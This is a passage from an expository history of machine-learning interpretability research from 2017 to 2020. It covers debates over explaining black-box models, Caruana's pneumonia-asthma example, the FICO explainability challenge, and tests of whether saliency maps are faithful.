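The levels might well rank the hospital's models differently. A list of three rules would score best on length and probably on forward simulation. Nurses might still catch more mistakes with a longer model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that experts might prefer one that confirms facts they know. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table of tasks and methods, filling it with results from real applications, and using machine learning to find out which tasks have similar needs. A nurse with one minute per patient and an auditor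 with a week would presumably have very different needs. Each cell needs its own experiment, so filling the table would take a lot of work, but researchers did run more user experiments from 2018 onwards.

### Explanations that please, and pictures that seem clear

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) describes a risk of testing explanations on people. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user's abilities, knowledge or preferences. Persuasion in this sense isn't always bad, since it includes even shortening an explanation. But if researchers publish and imitate whichever methods people rate highly, the field may gradually tune its explanations to biases that most people share.

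One of Herman's remedies is to include the user's expectations explicitly in the objective, through the penalty C × Σ(y_user − y_expl)². Here y_user is the output the user expects, y_expl is the output the explanation implies, and C, between 0 and 1, is how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a risk of 0.6, the nurse expects 0.3, explanation A implies 0.6, and explanation B implies 0.4. If we add the squared error against the model to Herman's penalty, A scores 0.09C and B scores 0.04 + 0.01C. B has the lower, better score whenever C is above 0.5, even though it misstates the model's output by 0.2. Ordinary user ratings might favor B in the same way, but they have no visible C that researchers could reduce.

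Herman's other remedy is to fit the most faithful explanation first and then simplify it. For instance, researchers could fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, cut it to 10, and measure how much faithfulness it loses.

Herman argued for this danger but didn't test it experimentally, and it depends on which test is used. In a forced choice, nurses may well pick B because it agrees with them, but in forward simulation B would lead them to predict 0.4, which would lower their score.

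Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, was suspicious of intuition itself. To picture a network's internal states, researchers must reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three. To picture what a single neuron responds to, they search for the image that activates it most. This search often produces noise unless they add a preference for natural-looking images, and the resulting image looks meaningful partly because of that preference.

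Offert's best example is a network that Yahoo trained to detect pornography. Gabriel Goh generated the images that the network rated least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Pornography has no natural opposite, so the landscapes probably came from whatever safe images Yahoo had used in training. "Not readmitted" is a similar category, since it covers patients who recovered, died or went to another hospital. A picture of the typical patient in that category would merge them into someone who doesn't exist. Offert recommended showing many images instead of one, which for the hospital would mean showing several contrasting patients.

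### Interpretable to whom?

At WHI in 2018, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues presented *Interpretable to Whom?*, which treats interpretability as a relation between a system and a particular person. The paper defines an explanation as the information a system gives about its decision, an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from that information, and transparency as how much the system reveals about its workings and training data. It distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to the system, and one person may have several.

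| Role | In the readmission example | What they might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The software company | How to improve the model |
| Operators | Nurses who enter records and read the scores | Whether they have entered the right data |
| Executors | Doctors who decide on home visits | Whether acting on the score is a good decision |
| Decision-subjects | A patient about to go home | Why they aren't getting a visit, and how to object |
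| Data-subjects | Past patients whose records trained the model | How the model uses their data |
| Examiners | A medical regulator | Whether an earlier decision was sound |

A heat map or a LIME formula doesn't help past patients, because they never see the model's outputs. They need transparency about the training data. If the hospital deletes a patient's record on request, a nearest-neighbour model changes at once because it looks up old cases directly, but a neural network stays the same until someone retrains it. For a regulator, an explanation generated during an investigation should match the one the doctor saw at the time.

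The roles can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders' fear that applicants who understand a model will game it. A hospital short of nurses might likewise worry that patients will claim to live alone.

They chose the roles by discussing scenarios and called their model a first draft. They couldn't agree on who the executor is in medicine, since doctors are responsible for treatment decisions but patients ultimately choose. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, uses only three roles: people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use them. The warning that a method can work for nurses and fail for patients seems more important than the number of roles.

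### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She presented an early version at a NeurIPS 2018 workshop on correcting trends in machine learning, and a journal published the paper in 2019.

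Her best-known argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box's calculation perfectly, it would be the same model, and the hospital could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. If the explanations agree with the black box 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and a nurse can't tell which.

Agreement on outputs isn't enough either, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as a feature, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She was arguing for interpretable models, which anyone could check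 for the use of race, rather than defending COMPAS.

Rudin disputed that black boxes make up for these faults with greater accuracy. She called the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. As in Su and colleagues' method, the objective penalises longer lists. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included.

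COMPAS, by contrast, uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin also gave a reason to expect accurate interpretable models elsewhere. When data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally well, and she called these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. She presented this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the readable model, because the search is often computationally hard.

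The readmission results partly support Rudin. The additive model came within 0.001 of LogitBoost, but plain logistic regression was about 0.03 behind, so the hospital would need the right interpretable model and someone able to build it. An additive model with thousands of attributes is also very different from a list of three rules. Rudin held that interpretability depends on the field and usually means some useful constraint on a model's form. That definition is broad enough to include both, as well as image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with stored examples. A viewer can see which parts the network matched but may not understand the measure of similarity it learned. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's view that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

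Rudin also suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban black-box models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposed a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black-box model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### The reply that useful models are often false

The main reply to Rudin is that explanations can be useful even though they are inaccurate. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that scientific explanations don't normally have to be strictly true. A physicist, for example, may deliberately ignore air resistance to explain why a ball falls as it does. The task is then to distinguish such helpful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

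*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper also objects to a double standard, since doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached their judgement.

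This is a good answer to the claim that explanations "must be wrong". A LIME formula can correctly show that two earlier admissions raised one patient's score, even though it holds only locally. The argument is a weaker answer to Rudin's recommendation, because the radiology experiment compared a black box with and without explanations, while Rudin's proposed ban applies where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations can't reliably reveal when a model relies on spurious correlations, which is what the hospital would most need to know about an error like the asthma one. Their case is strongest for x-rays and other images, where interpretable models are harder to define and build.

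### Which disagreements were about words

The disagreement over whether a regression with 4,000 features is interpretable is verbal, because it would disappear if both sides described the model instead of calling it interpretable or not. Lipton and Caruana could agree that a doctor can inspect any one of its weights and that nobody can hold all of them in mind. Similarly, Tomsett and colleagues use "interpretability" for something a person gains and Rudin uses it for a property of models, but the two uses are compatible. The word "mechanistic" led to similar disagreements in the 2020s.

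The dispute over "explanation" is partly about terminology. Rudin proposed calling approximations "summaries of predictions" instead. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also distinguished simplified models from what philosophers and sociologists call explanations, but valued these models as a way for trained professionals to answer "what if" questions. A nurse would learn the same things from a LIME formula under either name. The name still matters, because a patient who receives an "explanation" will probably take it for the actual reason. The dispute is also about what people can learn from an approximation, whatever it is called. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) allows that an approximation can give people a weak grasp of the model as a whole, but not an understanding of why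 the model behaves as it does.

Other disagreements were about facts, and experiments can help settle them. Researchers can test whether an interpretable model matches a black box on the same patients, and whether the explanations nurses like best lead them into mistakes. Choosing between the models when the interpretable one is slightly less accurate is partly a question of values. The hospital would have to weigh patients who miss a visit because of the lower accuracy against patients harmed by a black-box error that its doctors could have found and corrected in an interpretable model.

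## The NIPS 2017 debate on whether interpretability is necessary

On 7 December 2017, at the NIPS symposium on Interpretable Machine Learning in Long Beach, California, four researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands, who had helped run a workshop on the subject the year before, organised the symposium with Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana. They called for new interpretable models, ways of understanding existing ones, and arguments for or against interpretability in general. The symposium's proceedings list 25 papers. Most propose or apply a method, but a few, including Herman's and one by Lipton, criticise how researchers were approaching the subject.

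The official NeurIPS programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists only those three speakers. LeCun was then Facebook's director of AI research, and Caruana worked at Microsoft. A statistician who blogged about the debate a few weeks later counted four men. The fourth was probably Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University, who would have argued on LeCun's side against Caruana and Simard.

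Caruana set out his case in his own papers and slides, but this account of LeCun's remarks on stage comes from a viewer who summarised the recording in a comment on the statistician's blog. The statistician, relying on a Twitter summary, had accused LeCun of ignoring how clinical trials work. The viewer replied that LeCun had described their stages. Both men drew their main examples from medicine, so they were arguing about operational safety rather than about systems that might deceive their testers.

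### Caruana's pneumonia example

In the mid-1990s Caruana worked on predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

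The researchers worried about a link between asthma and a lower risk of death, which they had noticed in the rules another program learned from the same data. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma get intensive care, and they also pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

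The team assumed that the networks had learned the same thing, although they couldn't inspect them to check. They knew ways to correct this problem, such as retraining a network without the asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too.

Testing couldn't reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The team had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and set aside 4,352 of the records for testing. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) analyses the same number of patients and describes them all as inpatients. These are probably the same people, in which case the data include nobody who was treated at home.

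Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get the usual intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. Model A predicts a 5% risk of death for each of them, and model B predicts 20%. On records of hospital patients, the average squared error is 0.0475 for A and 0.07 for B. A therefore scores better on the test, although B gives the right risk for deciding whom to send home. More records of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in A.

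Cooper and colleagues (1997) published the original comparison as *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. Each model picked a given share of the patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the proportion of those patients who had died. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, all of them had error rates below 1.5%. If intensive care had saved an asthmatic patient's life, any model that called the patient low-risk would have been counted as correct.

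Caruana thinks an insurer forecasting its costs should use the asthma pattern, because asthmatic patients will keep getting intensive care whatever the insurer predicts. But a hospital can't use it, because the hospital's decisions would change the care that made the pattern true.

### How an additive model exposes the error

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model that also allows for pairs of features:

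g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, p, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline b is the same for everyone. Each fᵢ is the curve for one feature. Each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features, and a doctor can view it as a heat map.

The training program first fits the single-feature curves by combining many shallow decision trees, then searches for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia data have 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model uses 10. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for LogitBoost and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the team lost no accuracy on these data by using a model they could read.

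The example patient is a 40-year-old with asthma who is breathing fast. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, which is close to the real death rate, and −0.25 is roughly the real model's value for patients under 50. The other numbers are invented.

| Term | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
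| Fast breathing | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Age and breathing together | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total | −2.50 | −2.10 | −1.70 |
| Risk of death, 1/(1 + e^−total) | 7.6% | 10.9% | 15.4% |

If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will send this patient home when it uses the model as learned. A doctor who looks at the asthma term can see that it has the wrong sign. Either correction keeps the patient in hospital and leaves the other terms unchanged.

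The doctor can't tell from the data which correction is right, because the data don't show how asthmatic patients fare without prompt treatment. In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical and advises keeping features like asthma in the data. Wheezing is another of the 46 features, so a model trained without the asthma feature could probably learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to recognise it.

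The additive model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had missed both patterns, which supports their decision not to trust the networks after finding only one such pattern.

Other curves were harder to judge. The risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people had retired and their activity or insurance had changed. It jumps again at about 86, which may be because doctors treated the very old differently or may be an accident of the data. Everyone on the project knew that asthma is dangerous, so that term was easy to question. With a less familiar feature, an expert might leave a harmful pattern alone or change one that was right.

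### The case for relying on tests

According to the viewer's summary, LeCun argued that testing is what matters in the end. He pointed out that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He also cited drug trials, which researchers run in stages, beginning with animals, and stop if too many patients die or if the drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong. Caruana answered with the asthma example and argued that people can find faults in the testing itself only if they can interpret the model. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful.

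LeCun had defended a similar view in another dispute that week. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award at the conference, had compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers often don't know why their methods work. He found this worrying in systems that affect healthcare and elections. LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong, as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) recounts. In his reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that understanding is good but inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

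Rahimi then said he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. Even a complete theory of why training works wouldn't have helped the pneumonia project. Its network had trained well, and the team needed to know what that network had learned from those particular records.

David Bau, who was about to start a dissertation on understandable models, took up both disputes eleven days after the debate. *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017) argues that testing can never be thorough, because even 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a few thousand randomly chosen patients can give a good estimate of a model's average error however many kinds of patient are possible, just as pollsters don't need to question every voter.

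Bau makes a stronger point when he adds that a sample describes the future only if the world stays the same. Climates, governments and technologies change, and adversaries adapt to any new computer system. In the pneumonia case, the hospital itself would have changed the conditions by sending home patients it used to admit. Bau concludes that people should be able to understand the rules a system follows, so they can anticipate what it will do in untested situations.

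### When a clinical trial would catch the asthma error

LeCun's comparison with medicines is a good argument for clinical trials but a weak one for the tests that machine-learning researchers usually run. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, whereas a test on old records measures how well a model predicts outcomes for patients who were treated without it.

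Some trials would miss the error too. Suppose a hospital records the pneumonia model's predictions for a year but lets doctors treat everyone as before. Asthmatic patients still go to intensive care, most survive, and the model's low risk scores look right. The result would be much the same if doctors saw the scores but ignored them for asthmatic patients. The harm might begin only later, once doctors began to trust the model.

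A randomised trial in which patients go home on the model's advice could catch the error, but only if the investigators examine deaths among asthmatic patients separately. Suppose that each of two groups has 20,000 patients, including 1,000 with asthma. In the group given usual care, 2,200 patients die, including 50 with asthma. In the other group, the model sends half of the asthmatic patients home, where 20% of them die, and 5% of the asthmatic patients kept in hospital also die. That makes 125 deaths among asthmatic patients, 75 more than with usual care.

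If nothing else changes, the totals are 2,275 deaths and 2,200. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly a quarter of such trials, so investigators who compare only the totals could easily conclude that the model is safe. If they count the asthmatic patients separately, they will find 125 deaths against 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

They would probably think of asthma, since doctors already regard it as a serious risk with pneumonia, but they might not think of chest pain. They also couldn't just check every group they can define, because some groups will differ by chance. If they read the model first, they would know which groups to watch.

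It could also prevent deaths. In this example, the trial reveals the error only because 75 people die from it, whereas the team in the 1990s rejected the networks before any trial. Drug researchers test on animals first for a similar reason.

The asthma example doesn't prove that interpretability is strictly necessary, because a large enough trial that counted the right patients would find the error without it. LeCun's position seems right for uses such as playing Go, where a wrong prediction does little harm and new data are very easy to get. Caruana's argument is strongest for uses such as hospital admission, where acting on a prediction changes the outcome and each mistake in a trial may injure someone.

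### What doctors would accept

The symposium also had a more conventional panel, which Caruana moderated. NeurIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017) lists Lipton as a fifth panellist. His paper for the symposium criticises both sides of the debate.

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) comes from what he considered a typical argument for interpretability, that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. He objected that few of the researchers who said this had asked doctors what they wanted. Bau's essay gives a reason to doubt the claim, since many of his physician friends regarded rigorous trials as the ultimate proof that something is useful and didn't much care about theories of why it should work. His evidence is anecdotal, but researchers who made claims about what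 doctors would accept often had no better evidence.

Lipton also complained that people blamed neural networks for problems that linear models share. The pneumonia project's logistic regression, for example, had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Its advantage was that the team could see and change the weight. Neither that model nor the later additive one contained the reason for the pattern, which the doctors supplied from what they knew about how hospitals treat asthma.

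Opponents of interpretability often said that people can't explain their own decisions either. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations may be incomplete or even dishonest, but he thought it absurd to dismiss them all. He also doubted that anyone who dismissed them in theory had stopped asking other people for reasons.

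LeCun was still making this argument six years later. According to Cassan's summary in *AI in Healthcare* of a conversation in December 2023, LeCun told the cardiologist Eric Topol that explanations are mostly rationalisations, and that passengers trust a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it. He said the answer was testing and clinical trials "more than explainability". Topol also put accuracy and benefit to patients first, but he regretted that many of the medical algorithms US regulators had already cleared had little of the solid evidence that LeCun's standard for trust requires.

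Caruana didn't soften his position either. He called a talk at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018 *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*.

### The explainability challenge

The symposium's programme also included an item called *Explainability challenge introduced*. This was almost certainly the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO announced on the same day with Google and several universities. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, FICO released anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 and asked entrants to predict who would fail to make a payment within 24 months.

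FICO's motive was partly legal. It already gave people reasons for its credit decisions, and said that lenders couldn't adopt machine-learning algorithms without explanations because the algorithms wouldn't meet regulatory requirements. Lenders subject to those requirements need explanations even if LeCun is right about testing.

A team from IBM Research won the challenge. Two undergraduates, Steffen Holter and Oscar Gomez, came second with their professor, Enrico Bertini, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. A team that included Rudin received a separate recognition award. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes that team's entry, a two-layer additive model. It groups related facts about an applicant into subscales, scores each subscale, and combines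 the scores into an overall risk. Users can also see similar past cases, the most important factors, or a short summary of the reasons for one decision, all consistent with the model. Chen and colleagues report that it was as accurate as neural networks on these data.

We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* presents the entry as a refusal to follow the rules, because teams were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. When FICO announced the winners, it described the task more loosely, as building models with both high accuracy and explainability, and an interpretable model fits that description. Either way, the result supports Rudin's view that people often accept a black box without checking whether they need one, although it comes from a single table of financial data.

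The judges' scoring was narrower than the challenge's aims. The winning team scored best in an evaluation of how useful its explanations were to data scientists who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read. This tested the explanations on people, which few interpretability papers did at the time. But those people were data scientists, and a refused applicant might need a quite different kind of explanation.

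## Workshop papers that tested whether explanations are faithful, 2017–2020

FICO's judges measured how useful explanations were to data scientists, but an explanation that people find useful can still misdescribe the model. From 2017, some researchers at the workshops turned from proposing new saliency maps to testing whether existing ones were faithful. They couldn't compare the maps with correct answers, because no one knew which pixels a network relied on. Instead, they worked out conditions that a faithful explanation should meet and checked whether popular methods met them.

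### One network, two explanations

Two days after the debate in Long Beach, the same conference hosted the workshop Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning. Its organisers wrote in their NIPS abstract that medical diagnosis and self-driving cars need a guarantee that the model relies on the right features.

Pieter-Jan Kindermans of Google gave a talk there on a simple way to make several explanation methods fail. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took a network that classifies handwritten digits, with black pixels coded as 0 and white ones as 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the change. If a neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b and the shift adds m to x, the new neuron replaces b with b − wᵀm and gets the same result. The two networks have the same weights and give the same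 output for every image, so a faithful method should give both the same explanation.

Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the effect of slightly increasing it, gives an explanation that depends on whether black or white is coded as zero. In the first network, black pixels are zero, so the background scores zero. In the second, white pixels are zero, so the strokes of the digit score zero instead.

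Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, adds up the gradients as a baseline image gradually turns into the real one. It passed this test with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues then designed a shift that made both methods display a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for a digit. Normalising the data first would undo the shifts they tried, but they warned that it wouldn't protect against every transformation.

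### The stability measure

The next WHI, in Stockholm in July 2018, included two more tests among the 17 papers in its *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. If e(x) is the list of scores that a method gives to the parts of input x, their measure is

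L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance ε of x

Suppose a hospital scales age and blood pressure from 0 to 1. Two patients differ by 0.03 in age and 0.04 in blood pressure, so the distance between them is 0.05. The explanation gives the two features scores of 0.6 and 0.1 for one patient, and 0.3 and 0.5 for the other. The distance between the scores is 0.5, which is 10 times the distance between the patients, so the ratio is 10. L is the largest such ratio in the neighbourhood, and a lower value means a more stable explanation.

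Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and compared seven methods. Three treat the model as a black box and vary its input: LIME, SHAP (which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features) and occlusion, which covers parts of an image. The other four use the network's internals: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers.

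None of the seven explanation methods was stable on handwritten digits. Adding noise to the images barely changed the classifier's confidence but changed the explanations considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog lowered the network's confidence in "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

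Overall, the methods that vary the input were less stable than those based on gradients, even though the search for the worst x′ was more likely to miss the worst cases for LIME and SHAP. Because these two methods are slow, the search had only 40 tries per input for them, compared with 200 for most other methods. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling, since two runs on the same input can give different scores.

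An explanation can be stable without being faithful. A method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect L of zero and explain nothing. A faithful map may also be unstable, because a network may respond very differently to two neighbouring images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised this problem. They thought someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic reliance on background noise, whereas someone trying to understand the phenomenon it predicts needs the stable part. L also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles L without changing the picture.

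In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the two researchers tried building stability into the model itself and found that increasing it made predictions less accurate. For existing models, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that L is at most G/(2σ) for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood and is less specific to the input.

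### Remove and retrain

Sara Hooker gave the next talk in Stockholm. The full paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), starts from an obvious test, which is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But an image with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are missing.

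They measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, and the original network had failed because the images were unfamiliar.

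Their benchmark therefore replaces the top-ranked pixels in the training images as well as the test images, trains five new networks on the modified images and averages their accuracy. The better the ranking, the lower the accuracy should be. They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, using a ranking that deliberately put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been replaced.

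The table gives their results on ImageNet after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| By an edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
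| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which combines scores from noisy copies of the image, also did badly. On photographs of birds, networks reached 66.65% accuracy with intact images and still reached 65.02% without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad had ranked highest. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

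Another figure from the same experiments complicates this result for SmoothGrad. When Hooker and colleagues kept only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels, accuracy was 64.64%, compared with 37.24% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking evidently contain nearly everything a network needs. This is probably because the scores have signs, so a pixel that counts strongly against an answer comes last in the ranking, although it matters as much as one that counts strongly in favour. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three simpler methods to remove the signs, these methods did slightly better than random, which is still poor for a map that a doctor might use to check a diagnosis. The "worse than random" result is thus partly due to how the scores are read.

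Retraining also weakens the test of faithfulness, because the new network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. It may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels very likely still informed the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

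Another objection is that the benchmark favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them. In a small experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as the leading methods. A smooth map removes whole regions, whereas a scattered one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer what is missing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects.

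The benchmark also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) had to use much smaller images. Integrated gradients again did poorly in its tests, despite satisfying formal axioms. GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, did well.

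### Sanity checks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues presented the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, at the main NeurIPS conference in December 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change.

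They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy on the training images, and a faithful map for them should also look different from the map for a network trained on the correct labels. They reasoned that if randomly reassigning the diagnoses for a set of CT scans did not change an explanation, it explained nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

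The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies those maps by GradCAM's, failed for the same reason. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The signs of their scores were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the image.

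An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a network that has a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a patch of even colour but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map can easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network relied on the bird.

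In a short note, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They tracked the raw scores instead of the maps. The scores for an image add up to roughly the difference between the network's output for that image and for a black one, so their total carries information about the model that a map leaves out. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, which discards the total. They replied that viewers of the map don't see the total anyway. Both sides seem right, since Sundararajan and Taly were defending the scores, while Adebayo and colleagues were criticising what people do with the maps.

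*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results also depend on the images. An ordinary picture of a digit contains little to highlight except the digit, whatever the network has learned. The paper uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different, so it passed the sanity check.

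Passing this check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because even a pattern of noise computed from the weights would change when the weights do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a newer kind of image network, finds that the network's maps change with the weights, and still takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees.

The tests also gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation passed Kindermans's shift test but failed the original random-weights test. The plain gradient passed both but did worse than chance in Hooker's benchmark. Researchers could no longer defend a saliency map by saying that it highlighted a sensible part of the picture, and passing a single test was not enough to show that the map was faithful.

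### Robustness and debugging workshops

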